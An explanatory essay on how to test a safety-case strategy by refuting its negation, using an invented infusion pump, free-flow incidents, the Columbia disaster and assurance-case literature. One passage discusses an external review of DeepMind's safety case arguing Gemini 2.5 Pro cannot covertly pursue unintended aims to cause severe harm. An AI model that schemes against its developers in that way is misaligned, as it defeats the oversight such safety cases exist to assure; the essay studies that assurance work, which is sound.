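# Testing a safety-case strategy by trying to refute its negation

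## What a safety-case strategy claims and what would contradict it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument splits one broad claim, the goal, into narrower claims, the subgoals, and splits those again until a test report or an analysis can settle each one. The step from a set of subgoals to their goal is called a strategy, and it claims that the subgoals together are enough to establish the goal. A strategy can be wrong even when all its subgoals are true. Its counter-hypothesis is that the subgoals are true and the goal is false, and one way to test the strategy is to try to show that this is impossible.

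Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, car, nuclear, aviation, medical, oil and defence industries now use safety cases. Older safety rules specified what engineers had to do, such as drilling rivet holes rather than punching them, or which evidence they had to collect. According to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the main novelty of safety cases is that somebody has to write down why the evidence is enough. "Assurance case" is the general name for such an argument, whether it concerns safety, security or another property.

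### Who writes a safety case and who judges it

The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and a regulator or other acceptance authority judges it. For example, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends that manufacturers send the agency a safety case before selling a new or modified medical infusion pump. FDA staff then review the case, using data from pumps already on the market to check its arguments.

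Rushby worries that a case written for one system may have no reviewers apart from its own developers and the regulator, whereas a whole community scrutinises an industry standard. The developers want the system to pass, so they are prone to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support and overlooking trouble. Charles Haddon-Cave found an example of what this can lead to in his inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins recounts that Haddon-Cave judged the aircraft's safety case to have missed the key dangers and to be "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Hawkins's remedy is to make the developers attack each split in the argument as they write it, before any outside reviewer sees the case.

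### Drawing the argument

Take an invented infusion pump. It delivers a drug from a bag through tubing into a patient's vein. A controller decides how fast the fluid should go, and a motor pushes it along. Part of the manufacturer's safety case reads:

- **G** (goal): the patient never receives fluid faster than 110% of the prescribed rate.
- **P1** (subgoal): the controller never commands more than 110% of the prescribed rate.
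- **P2** (subgoal): the motor never pushes fluid faster than the controller commands.

The strategy is to argue over the two parts that set the flow, the controller and the motor. The context is routine hospital use, with the bag hanging above the patient. If the doctor prescribes 100 millilitres an hour, G sets a limit of 110.

Two graphical notations are widely used for such arguments, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its current form. The British firm Adelard developed CAE. The two differ mostly in shapes, arrows and vocabulary, and *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) matches the main terms in a footnote. A GSN goal is a CAE claim, and a GSN strategy is a CAE argument. Bloomfield and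 Rushby prefer to call the latter an "argument step" so that "argument" can mean the whole tree.

| Role | GSN | CAE | In the pump's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the case must establish | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | G |
| Narrower claims offered in support | Subgoals (rectangles) | Subclaims | P1, P2 |
| The step from those to the goal | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument, or argument step | "Argue over controller and motor" |
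| The observations at the bottom | Solution (circle) | Evidence | Software analysis, motor tests |
| The conditions under which the claim applies | Context (its own box) | Description behind a claim, or a side claim | Routine hospital use, bag above patient |

In GSN, a solid arrowhead marks support, so solid-headed arrows run from G to the strategy and from the strategy to P1 and P2. A hollow arrowhead links a goal or strategy to its context. Rushby notes that CAE places more emphasis on the written justification of each step, which can be long, while GSN places more on the overall structure of the argument.

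The strategy parallelogram only describes the reasoning. The assertion lies in the support arrows taken as one unit. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, it is that the subgoals, if true, are "sufficient to establish" the goal. A critic therefore cannot object to P1's arrow alone, but must argue that P1 and P2 together are not sufficient. If the diagram has no strategy box, the critic should insert one, according to the standard.

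### Are the subgoals true, and would they be enough?

A reviewer of the pump's case must answer two questions. The first is whether P1 and P2 are true, which the reviewer judges from evidence such as code analysis, bench tests and the records of the people who ran them. The second is whether P1 and P2, if true, would be enough for G. That depends on what else could move fluid into the patient, so evidence that the controller and the motor meet P1 and P2 does not answer it.

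The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats the two questions as separate steps in its review procedure. Reviewers first ask whether the premises together are strong enough for the conclusion, and only then check that the cited evidence exists, supports the claims and deserves trust. This order makes sense because even perfect evidence for the subgoals doesn't establish the goal if the subgoals are insufficient.

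*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, 2025) makes the same distinction formally. It gives one value to the strategy and one to the argument under each subgoal, and takes the lowest as the value of the whole. The whole can fail because the strategy lacks a subgoal it needs or because some subgoal lacks support. The goal loses its support either way, but the repairs differ. An unsupported subgoal needs better evidence or a fix to the component it describes, while a missing subgoal needs a new claim and perhaps a new part in the machine.

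Suppose a rounding error lets the controller command 130% of the prescribed rate. P1 is then false and the patient may well get too much, but the strategy survives untouched, because it offers G only on the condition that P1 and P2 hold. To contradict the strategy, a critic has to leave both subgoals standing. In words, the counter-hypothesis is:

> In some circumstance of routine hospital use, the controller never commands more than 110% of the prescribed rate, the motor never pushes fluid faster than commanded, and the patient still receives fluid faster than 110% of the prescribed rate.

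Gravity can make G fail while P1 and P2 hold. The bag hangs above the patient, and if nothing pinches the tubing shut, the fluid runs in under its own weight. This can happen whether the controller commands 100 millilitres an hour or nothing at all, and even when the motor works correctly. P2 limits only what the motor pushes. If P2 were instead the claim that the *pump* never delivers fluid faster than commanded, gravity flow would make it false, and this objection to the strategy would no longer apply. The problem would then be the evidence, because tests of the motor could not support so broad a claim.

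The pump is invented, but the gap is a known hazard. ECRI's *Advancing Patient Safety Through Better Designs or Processes* calls it free flow, meaning unrestricted gravity flow when someone intended a metered delivery. ECRI, which evaluates medical devices, warned about it in 1982. Many pumps had effective protection by the early 2000s, and this protection is now standard. FDA still lists free flow among the hazards that a pump's safety case should address, with a damaged fluid path as one possible cause. TechNation describes an ECRI investigation of a pump that had been in service for about a month without its platen door. A patient received roughly 50 millilitres a minute through it by gravity, or 3,000 millilitres an hour, which is about 27 times the invented pump's limit.

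One hospital case fits the pattern almost exactly. *Tubing Misload Allows Free Flow Event with Smart*, by clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, describes a heart operation three weeks after their hospital introduced a new pump model. The pump held a bottle of nitroglycerin, which lowers blood pressure, and staff had paused it. When the pump is paused, a row of mechanical fingers normally presses the tubing against the door and blocks all flow. This time, a misplaced hard plastic fitting on the tubing held the door slightly away from the fingers. The door still latched, and latching it opened the clamp that would otherwise have stopped the flow. When someone opened the last clamp on the line to the patient, his blood pressure dropped. It recovered within minutes, and staff did not discover until then that the bottle was empty. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

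This was a "smart" pump whose software held dosing limits for each drug, a feature a manufacturer would cite in support of P1. The limits made no difference because the drug was flowing without a command to deliver it. The hospital had already run a failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic study of how each part might fail and what would follow. The analysis, which the clinicians call lengthy and thorough, did not predict this failure. This is some evidence that a gap between subgoals and goal can remain even after careful work on the parts.

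### Deductive and inductive steps

The effect of a single counterexample depends on how strong a link the strategy asserts between the subgoals and the goal. In a deductive step, the subgoals entail the goal, so within the context the goal must be true whenever the subgoals are. In an inductive step, they make the goal likely without guaranteeing it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of arguing that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph. But the vehicle may be on a private road. That possibility refutes the argument as a deduction, but the argument may still be good as an induction, because most cars going that fast are on public roads.

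The pump's strategy can be read in the same two ways. On the deductive reading, gravity flow refutes it, however rare the event. On the inductive reading, P1 and P2 only make over-delivery unlikely in routine use. One free flow in ten million infusions would be consistent with that, but free flow every time a nurse opened the pump door would contradict it. An inductive step can therefore survive a counterexample only if someone shows that the circumstance is rare enough. P1 and P2 do not establish this, so it has to be shown separately.

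Safety engineers disagree about whether to demand deductive or inductive steps. Hawkins describes safety arguments as mostly inductive, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group agrees, although its phrase "sufficient to establish" sounds deductive. The group warns that a determined critic can in theory always find an extra fact that defeats an inductive step, and it advises judgement so that reviewers avoid "chasing an unattainable deductive argument".

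Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They add a side claim to close the gap. For the pump, this would be a third subgoal, **P3**: fluid moves only when the motor drives it. P3 needs its own evidence, perhaps tests of a valve that stays shut unless the motor is running. When a strategy works through a list of hazards or components, the side claim is that the list is complete. While a design is still changing, they would even accept a dummy side claim amounting to "something missing here", which stays in the diagram, not yet supported, as a reminder.

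The argument for their position is practical. Rushby points out that there is no generally agreed way to assess an inductive argument, so a reviewer has no clear test to apply and the author is tempted to add extra material as a precaution. With a deductive step, the reviewer knows what to look for, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. This moves the doubt into the side claims rather than removing it, and someone must still weigh evidence that a list is complete or that a valve never leaks. Rushby calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice. The deductive standard seems right for a step as small as the pump's, where the goal contains the word "never". It is much harder to meet near the top of a case, where the goal is something like "the pump is adequately safe" and the subgoals are a list of known hazards.

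### What the literature calls it

"Counter-hypothesis" does not appear to be an established term for the negation of a strategy, but the idea is familiar under other names. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group comes closest when it tells reviewers to consider whether the premises could be true but the conclusions false. It calls this "undercutting", an attack on the reasoning, as opposed to "rebuttal", an attack on the conclusion, and it calls any such objection a "challenge". Rushby uses "defeater", which for a step of this kind means a reason to doubt that the subclaims entail the claim, and he compares looking for defeaters in an argument to looking for hazards in a machine. An older term, "counter-argument", appears in the title of Armstrong and Paynter (2004), *The Deconstruction of Safety Arguments Through Adversarial Counter-Argument*.

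In Hawkins's example, the goal is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The strategy is to argue over the three hazards in the manufacturer's log, with a subgoal for each: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Experience with earlier pumps then reveals a fourth hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. All three subgoals could be true of a pump that gives its user a dangerous rash. Hawkins records the finding as a challenge to the hazard log and answers it by adding the hazard to the log and a matching subgoal to the argument.

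In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a "counterclaim" is the negation of a single claim, while a "counter-case" is a whole assurance case for the negation of the top claim. The counterclaim to G is that the patient at some point receives fluid faster than 110% of the prescribed rate. Either a faulty controller or gravity would make that true, but only gravity counts against the strategy.

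## What refuting the negation proves, and how it differs from direct proof

In classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics and engineering, refuting the counter-hypothesis proves the strategy as firmly as deriving the goal from the subgoals does. A reviewer can still go wrong by stating the strategy too weakly or by mistaking a failure to find a counterexample for a refutation.

### The strategy as a formula

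Call the context K. It contains every possible circumstance that fits what the safety case states about the system and its use, whether or not it has ever happened. For the infusion pump, one circumstance is a pump together with one infusion from start to finish. If the case does not state how the pump's valve works, K includes pumps with good valves and pumps with none. For subgoals g1 to gn and a goal G, the strategy is:

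> For every circumstance in K: if g1 and … and gn hold, then G holds.

The counter-hypothesis is its negation:

> In some circumstance in K: g1 and … and gn hold, and G does not.

A single circumstance can sustain the counter-hypothesis, whereas refuting it means ruling out all of K.

Safety-case diagrams do not force this reading. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that the semantics of GSN "remain largely informal", which leaves experts to judge how to read a split logically. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, do fix a reading. They treat each step as a material implication, an if-then statement that is false in only one of four cases:

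| Subgoals | Goal | "If the subgoals hold, then the goal holds" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

The if-then statement is too weak if it covers only the actual pump. Suppose the only subgoal is "the pump's casing is blue", and the pump happens never to over-deliver. The statement is then true, although the casing has nothing to do with the flow, and it stays true even if the casing turns out to be red. The counter-hypothesis becomes "the casing is blue and this pump over-delivers". Nobody can refute that by looking at the subgoal unless they already know G, which the case is supposed to establish.

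Quantifying over K removes the problem, because K contains blue pumps with faulty controllers. (If G held throughout K regardless, the case would need no subgoals.) Murphy includes both readings. A single split is sound if its subgoals imply the goal, and a subgoal about the blue casing could do so by luck. A template, or reusable pattern for splitting goals, is valid only if the implication holds for every model that meets a stated condition. Bloomfield and colleagues guard against luck differently, by requiring developers to believe each reasoning step a priori, from thinking about the system and understanding it rather than measuring it. The step from a blue casing to a safe flow rate fails this requirement, because understanding the system gives no reason to believe it.

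### Two proofs of the same strategy

For the pump, let R be the prescribed rate. At any moment, let C be the rate the controller commands, M the rate at which the motor pushes fluid, and F the rate at which the patient receives it. The claims, including the repair P3, become inequalities that must hold at every moment:

- **P1**: C ≤ 1.1R
- **P2**: M ≤ C
- **P3**: F ≤ M
- **G**: F ≤ 1.1R

The direct proof starts with any circumstance in K where P1, P2 and P3 hold, and any moment in it. At that moment, F ≤ M ≤ C ≤ 1.1R. The moment was arbitrary, so G holds.

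The indirect proof starts from the assumption that in some circumstance P1, P2 and P3 hold but G fails. Then F > 1.1R at some moment. By P3, M is at least F, so M > 1.1R. By P2, C is at least M, so C > 1.1R. This contradicts P1, so there is no such circumstance.

Both proofs use the same three inequalities, in opposite orders. Without P3, both fail at the same step, because nothing connects what the patient receives to what the motor pushes.

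Writing the proof out also shows that P3 was ambiguous. "Fluid moves only when the motor drives it" could mean only that the flow stops when the motor stops, which a valve that closes when the motor stops would ensure. But the valve is open while the motor runs, and gravity could add to the motor's flow. The proof needs the stricter claim that the patient never receives fluid faster than the motor is pushing it.

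In this example the indirect proof tells us as much as a direct proof would. It can tell us less when the goal is that at least one of several things happens. Suppose the pump's tubing has a clamp and a valve, and the goal is that at least one of them is shut whenever the door is open. The subgoals are that no fluid flows while the door is open, and that fluid always flows if the clamp and valve are both open. The indirect proof is that if neither were shut while the door was open, fluid would flow, which contradicts the first subgoal. This proves that at least one is shut, but not which. A direct proof might show that opening the door releases a spring, which closes the clamp. An engineer with that proof knows that the spring matters and that a cheaper valve would do no harm. With only the indirect proof, the engineer would have to check whether the goal still holds after any change to either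 part.

An indirect proof can also succeed merely because the subgoals contradict each other. Suppose someone adds a subgoal P4, that every infusion begins with a rapid dose commanded at twice the prescribed rate. P4 contradicts P1, so no circumstance satisfies all the subgoals. The counter-hypothesis is then false, but so is the hypothesis that the subgoals hold and G succeeds. The same subgoals would also "prove" that the patient always receives too much. A reviewer should therefore check that the contradiction disappears when the denial of G is removed. If it remains, the refutation does not support G.

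### The intuitionistic objection

Some logicians reject part of this reasoning. Intuitionistic logic, which grew out of work L. E. J. Brouwer began in 1907, drops the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") and the rule that "not not A" gives A. To prove "A or B", an intuitionist must prove one of the two, so the argument about the clamp and the valve would not count as a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, in this logic deriving an absurdity from an assumption "only proves negative statements".

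*Proof of negation and proof by contradiction* (Mathematics and Computation, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of proof that look alike because both start with "suppose" and end in a contradiction. A proof of negation supposes A and concludes "not A", which both classical and intuitionistic logic accept. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational is a proof of negation, because "irrational" means "not rational". A proof by contradiction supposes "not A" and concludes A, which intuitionists do not accept in general.

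Refuting the counter-hypothesis is at first only a proof of negation: no circumstance in K has the subgoals true and G false. The disagreement concerns what follows:

1. Take any circumstance in K in which the subgoals hold.
2. Suppose that G is false there. The counter-hypothesis would then be true, and the reviewer has refuted it.
3. So it is not the case that G is false there: not not G.
4. Therefore G.

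Intuitionists accept the first three steps, but they accept the fourth only with a further reason specific to G. One such reason is that G is decidable, meaning that there is a proof of "G or not G". In that case, G must hold because step 3 has excluded "not G".

But the argument works as long as G is stable, a weaker condition than decidability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls G stable if "not not G" implies G. Every decidable statement is stable, and so is every negated statement, because three negations are equivalent to one, as Brouwer proved.

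The pump's goal, G, is a negation, since "the patient never receives fluid faster than 110% of the prescribed rate" means that there is no moment at which F exceeds 1.1R. G is not decidable for exact quantities, because a flow and its limit might agree to every decimal place calculated so far. But G is stable because it is a negation, so even an intuitionist can take step 4. Any goal of the form "this bad event never happens" is stable for the same reason.

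The objection is stronger when the goal is that something good must happen. One of Murphy's examples is that whenever a system reaches an alarm state, it eventually reaches a safe state. An indirect proof might show that the system cannot stay out of a safe state forever, but not how long it could take to reach one, and a long delay could harm a patient. If the system's model has finitely many states, the objection no longer applies, because a program called a model checker can explore all the model's possible behaviour and determine whether the goal holds.

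Takeyama and Kinoshita (2012), in *Assurance Case as a Proof in a Theory*, formulated an assurance case as a proof in Agda, a programming and proof language based on constructive type theory. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, considered requiring intuitionistic logic but decided against it. They prefer positive arguments, but they think it would be very onerous to check that no step uses excluded middle by accident. They add that most cases split a goal over a list of hazards, and nobody can know that such a list is complete, so the argument amounts to "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

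The first reason is persuasive, but the second has little to do with the choice of logic. "We know of no unsafe circumstance" is weaker than "there is no unsafe circumstance", and the rule about double negation does not let us infer the stronger claim from the weaker one. A classical logician with an incomplete hazard list would have to justify that inference just as an intuitionist would.

### Exact defeaters and the step from "not unsafe" to "safe"

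Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method lets reviewers prove a claim by refuting its negation. They do this with what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, which is a defeater whose claim is the negation of the claim it targets. If reviewers refute the exact defeater, the target claim counts as true. If they sustain it, the target counts as false, and if they can do neither, the target remains unsupported. Other defeaters only cast doubt on a claim, so refuting one only removes that doubt.

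The only support for a claim targeted by an exact defeater is the refutation of that defeater. For example, to argue that a newly installed light works, the developer attaches the exact defeater "the light is faulty" and then refutes every reason why it could be. Eliminative argumentation builds whole cases this way, by trying to refute "the system is unsafe". A successful refutation establishes that the system is not unsafe, which in classical logic implies that it is safe.

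That last step depends on the two claims being true opposites. Suppose a hospital calls a pump "unsafe" when somebody has found a dangerous fault in it, and "safe" when it has passed every test. A new, untested pump is neither, so the hospital learns almost nothing by refuting "unsafe". Software cannot easily detect this problem because people write the claims in ordinary language. In the tool for Assurance 2.0, the developer has to declare that one claim is the negation of the other.

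It is easy to declare one claim an exact defeater of another when the two are not negations of each other. Bloomfield and colleagues use "the bulb has a long life" as an exact defeater of "the bulb is OK now but wears out", and add that the developer should justify the pairing, possibly by refining the claims. As worded, both claims are false of a bulb that is already dead, so they are not each other's negations. A long life does rule out wearing out soon, which is the inference the example needs. But the reverse inference fails, because a dead bulb does not have a long life, and the rules would then imply that it is OK now.

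An exact defeater can target a claim or another defeater but not a reasoning step, so to test a strategy, the developer must first write it out as a claim, such as "P1, P2 and P3 are enough for G", and aim the counter-hypothesis at that claim. An exact defeater aimed at G would only be the counterclaim to G, which a faulty controller could make true.

Bloomfield and colleagues also warn against answering "not A" with only "not not A", which in classical logic is equivalent to A and so adds nothing to the argument. A refutation has to introduce something new, such as the inequality F ≤ M.

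### Proof, elimination by list and survived search

People say they have "refuted" a counter-hypothesis after doing any of three different things, only one of which is a proof as it stands.

A **deductive refutation** derives a contradiction from the counter-hypothesis and stated premises, as the indirect proof for the pump did. A computer can do this part. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, describes solvers that either verify a formula or return a counterexample to it. Suppose the prescribed rate is 100 millilitres an hour, and an engineer gives such a solver P1, P2 and the denial of G. It could return C = 0, M = 0 and F = 3,000, which describes a paused pump in free flow. If the engineer added P3, the solver would report that no values satisfy all the conditions. The engineer could also run the subgoals without the denial of G, which would expose a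 conflict like the one between P1 and P4.

The solver determines only whether the inequalities are consistent, so somebody still has to judge whether they describe the pump. Rushby distinguishes "logic doubt", which is about the reasoning, from "epistemic doubt", which is about whether our knowledge of the system is accurate and complete. Mechanical checking can largely remove logic doubt, but epistemic doubt needs human review.

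**Elimination by list** means writing down the ways in which the counter-hypothesis could be true and refuting each one. For the pump without P3, reviewers might list gravity, a nurse squeezing the bag, and a second pump pushing fluid back through a shared line. Suppose they show that none of these can make the patient receive too much. They have proved that the counter-hypothesis is not true *in any of the listed ways*. To refute it altogether they need a completeness claim:

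> If the counter-hypothesis is true, it is true in one of the listed ways.

With that premise, the elimination becomes a deductive refutation. Murphy's proof for splits of this kind shows where the premise is needed. The goal is that every member of a set S has some property. The developer picks smaller sets X1 to Xn and makes it a subgoal for each that all its members have the property. Any member of S must belong to at least one of the smaller sets, say Xk, so by the subgoal for Xk it has the property. The first step, that the member belongs to at least one smaller set, is the completeness claim, and the proof fails without it.

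Sometimes this claim is easy to establish. If the pump's software defines exactly four operating modes, a list of those four is complete, and anyone can check it against the code. Hazards are different because no document defines every way the world can interfere with a pump. Rushby considers the rule that a system is safe if it is safe for each of its hazards. Applying the rule requires the premise that all the hazards have been listed. He notes that justifying this premise would be a major part of the safety case, yet lies outside the formal verification. The Wisconsin hospital's careful failure analysis had also produced a list, but it omitted the misplaced tubing fitting.

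A **survived search** is an honest search that finds no counterexample. Engineers might simulate 10,000 infusions with different bag heights, drugs and interruptions and never see the patient receive too much while the subgoals held. They can then report that they know of no counterexample, but to conclude that none exists, they would need to show that the search covered every circumstance in K. A model checker can do this for a finite model, and its search then counts as a proof about that model. No set of simulated or real infusions can cover all possible infusions, although the search may still be good evidence.

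### Treating the unproved as false

A more basic mistake is to count the counter-hypothesis as refuted because nobody has proved it. In computing, this inference is called negation as failure, where a program accepts "not p" when it has failed to prove p. Ordinary, or strict, negation requires a proof that p is false.

Some logic programming languages have both kinds of negation, and Bloomfield and colleagues explain how they differ. Under strict negation, p and "not p" can never both be true. But if neither has been proved, then "p is not proved" and "'not p' is not proved" are both true. So a program with no information about gravity would correctly output that it cannot prove that the pump over-delivers, but it could not prove that the pump doesn't over-deliver either.

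Negation as failure is useful when the question is about the safety case rather than the system. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, translate assurance cases into logical rules and run the top claim as a query. If the query fails, they run its negation to find out why. They tested this on a case for ArduCopter, open-source software for small drones, with a rule that every assessment of the drone must be complete. The program flagged the security assessment because the case didn't state that anyone had completed it. This is a gap in the case, but the program could not determine whether anyone had in fact completed the assessment.

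Bloomfield and colleagues make a related point about claims that reviewers have neither proved nor disproved. If the claim is "the system is safe", a lack of support means that more work is needed. If it is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", a lack of support means that the claim is in effect false, because an argument with a gap does not establish its conclusion.

Organisations can make the same mistake as a carelessly written program. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers had to prove unequivocally that the strike endangered the flight before managers would try to get the pictures. The board called this "a reversal of the usual requirement". The shuttle broke up on its return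 to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

The managers treated "nobody has proved that it is unsafe" as if it meant "it is safe". The engineers could not prove that it was unsafe partly because the managers had denied them the pictures they needed. They did have some evidence, because the mathematical tool they used to estimate the damage predicted that the debris would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers themselves had discounted this result because they judged that the tool overestimated damage. The tool was not designed for debris of that size.

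### A false subgoal does not make the goal false

The last of these errors, which logicians call denying the antecedent, starts from the premise that if the subgoals hold, the goal holds, and concludes from a false subgoal that the goal is false. This inference fails because, in the table of the four cases, the if-then statement is true in both rows where the subgoals are false, whether the goal is true or false.

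P1 is false for the controller whose rounding error makes it command 130% of the prescribed rate. But if the motor is too weak to push fluid faster than 105% of that rate, and P3 holds, the patient is still within the limit. The safety case no longer supports G, so the manufacturer needs to fix the controller or argue from the motor instead, but P1 being false doesn't show that the patient receives too much. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore mark a goal as unsupported, not false, when one of its subgoals is false. Marking it false would be legitimate only if the subgoals were equivalent to the goal, so that the goal could not hold without them.

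The fallacy is tempting for anyone who builds a case against a system by negating each part of its safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss a system S with two redundant subsystems, A and B, either of which is enough for safety. Their negative case treats "A is not working safely" as sufficient for "S is unsafe", but they caution that deriving a negative case this way is invalid in general and needs careful justification. Here the justification would depend on what "not working safely" means. If it means that A has stopped, B keeps S safe and the inference fails. The inference holds only if A is doing something harmful that B cannot prevent.

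## How to state the counter-hypothesis so that it can be refuted

To draft the counter-hypothesis, a reviewer should decide what the goal means, settle the context, copy the subgoals, negate only the goal, and list the ways the result could be true, in that order. The order matters because a reviewer who chooses definitions after finding a counterexample can always choose ones that rule it out.

### Fix what the goal means

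The goal for the pump, G, is that the patient never receives fluid faster than 110% of the prescribed rate. "Never" needs a start and an end, so here it covers the time from when a nurse connects the tubing to the patient until someone disconnects it, including any pauses.

A rate also has to be measured over some period. Suppose the motor moves in small steps, so that the flow jumps above the limit with each step and then drops to nothing. Nobody would call that an overdose, so every rate in the argument is an average over one minute. At 100 millilitres an hour, the prescribed amount is 1.67 millilitres a minute and the limit is 1.83. P2 has to use the same one-minute average as G. If P2 limited only the motor's hourly average, it would still be true if the motor pushed a whole hour's fluid in one minute and then stopped.

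"Prescribed rate" could mean the rate the doctor ordered or the rate a nurse typed into the pump. Suppose the doctor orders 100 and the nurse types 1,000. If G refers to the doctor's order and P1 to the typed number, both subgoals can be true while the patient gets ten times the intended dose, which is a counterexample to the strategy. If both refer to the doctor's order, the typing error makes P1 false, so the case is not a counterexample. The second reading is better, but it requires the manufacturer to have evidence for P1 that covers typing errors, which an analysis of the software alone may not provide.

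Numerical claims need a tolerance as well. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines "acceptably reliable" as a probability of failure on demand below 0.001, with 99% statistical certainty. *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) considers the claim that a physical right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of 5. No real side is exactly 5, so without a tolerance the negation would be true of practically any such triangle. The paper therefore reads the claim as "within 0.02 of 5 with 99% confidence".

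They then assume, at 99% confidence, that the two known sides are accurate to 0.02 and the angle to one degree. This gives them only 66% confidence that the remaining side is within 0.02 of 5. To reach 99% confidence, they have to widen the range to 0.05. Most of the uncertainty comes from the angle, since an angle of 91 degrees instead of 90 gives a side of about 5.04. The measurements therefore do not support the claim as they defined it, although Pythagoras's theorem still holds.

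*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a safety case that left a key term undefined. Google DeepMind had argued that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, but the published case did not define "severe harm". The outside reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. That let them proceed, but a developer can answer any counterexample built on someone else's definition by saying that it meant something else by the term.

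### Fix the context

The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 defines an inference as a step that derives a claim from subclaims under a specified context. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, say that the context should describe the system, its environment and its intended use. For the pump, a reviewer might write:

- **System:** the pump, the bag and the tubing, with no assumption that a valve blocks the flow.
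- **Environment:** a hospital ward, with the bag hanging above the patient and possibly a second pump feeding the same line.
- **Use:** nurses start, pause and stop infusions, change bags and open the pump door.

Each line decides which counterexamples count. If the manufacturer excluded shared infusion lines, a second pump could no longer support the counter-hypothesis, but the manufacturer would have to tell hospitals not to connect one. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein accept this kind of narrowing in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). If a system sometimes fails in the cold, its developer can either fix it or claim only that it works above freezing and warn users of that limit. The pump's manufacturer could not deal with gravity this way, because a claim limited to bags hanging below the patient would exclude the routine use that the case is about.

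The DeepMind case covered "internal deployment", and its reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also wanted to know how long the case would stay valid, because the developer was working to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack.

### Copy the subgoals and negate only the goal

The reviewer should copy P1 and P2 word for word, even when a better wording is obvious. Changing "motor" to "pump" in P2, for instance, would hide the gravity problem.

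The flaw may be a loosely worded subgoal. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a case in which the goal is that a system is reliable and the subgoal is that it "passed N tests". If failures along the way do not matter, almost any system will pass N tests eventually, so an unreliable system can satisfy the subgoal. They replace the subgoal with "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". A reviewer who silently assumed this meaning would have hidden the problem, so it is better to report it, let the developer change the wording and then redraft the counter-hypothesis.

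Negating G changes "never" to "at least once". The pump's counter-hypothesis therefore keeps P1 and P2 unchanged and adds that, in at least one minute of some infusion within the stated context, the patient receives fluid at more than 110% of the prescribed rate.

### List the ways it could be true

The wording already tells us something about where to look. P1 and P2 together keep the motor within 110% of the prescribed rate. If the patient receives more than that, some of the fluid must be arriving without the motor pushing it at the time. It can come from three places:

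| Source of the extra fluid | Example | Why P1 and P2 can still hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bag, through the pump | Gravity pulls the fluid down, or a nurse squeezes the bag | Nothing has commanded this flow, and the motor is not pushing it |
| The tubing between pump and patient | A kink blocks the tubing, fluid builds up behind it, and the kink opens | The motor pushed the stored fluid earlier, at a permitted rate |
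| A junction in that tubing | A second pump feeds the same line | P1 and P2 concern only the first pump |

Even half a millilitre of stored fluid, released at once, would raise the minute's total from 1.67 to 2.17 millilitres, over the limit of 1.83.

The left-hand column lists every possible source because the fluid must come from somewhere. The examples are not exhaustive, since something other than gravity or a nurse's hand might drive fluid through the pump. The reviewer should therefore try to refute each row as a whole. A test showing that nobody can squeeze the bag hard enough would rule out one example without refuting the row.

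Adding P3 (the patient never receives fluid faster than the motor is pushing it) rules out every row. The table is still useful because it lists the ways P3 could be false. For example, a valve that closes whenever the motor stops would not prevent the surge when a kink opens while the motor is running.

### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative induction is the method of listing the reasons why a claim might be false and then refuting them. Francis Bacon proposed it in 1620 as a way to establish scientific theories, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed it further in the twentieth century. Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute adapted it to assurance cases, and their version is called eliminative argumentation. In it, confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt the claim and eliminate them, so supporting evidence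 matters only for the doubts it removes.

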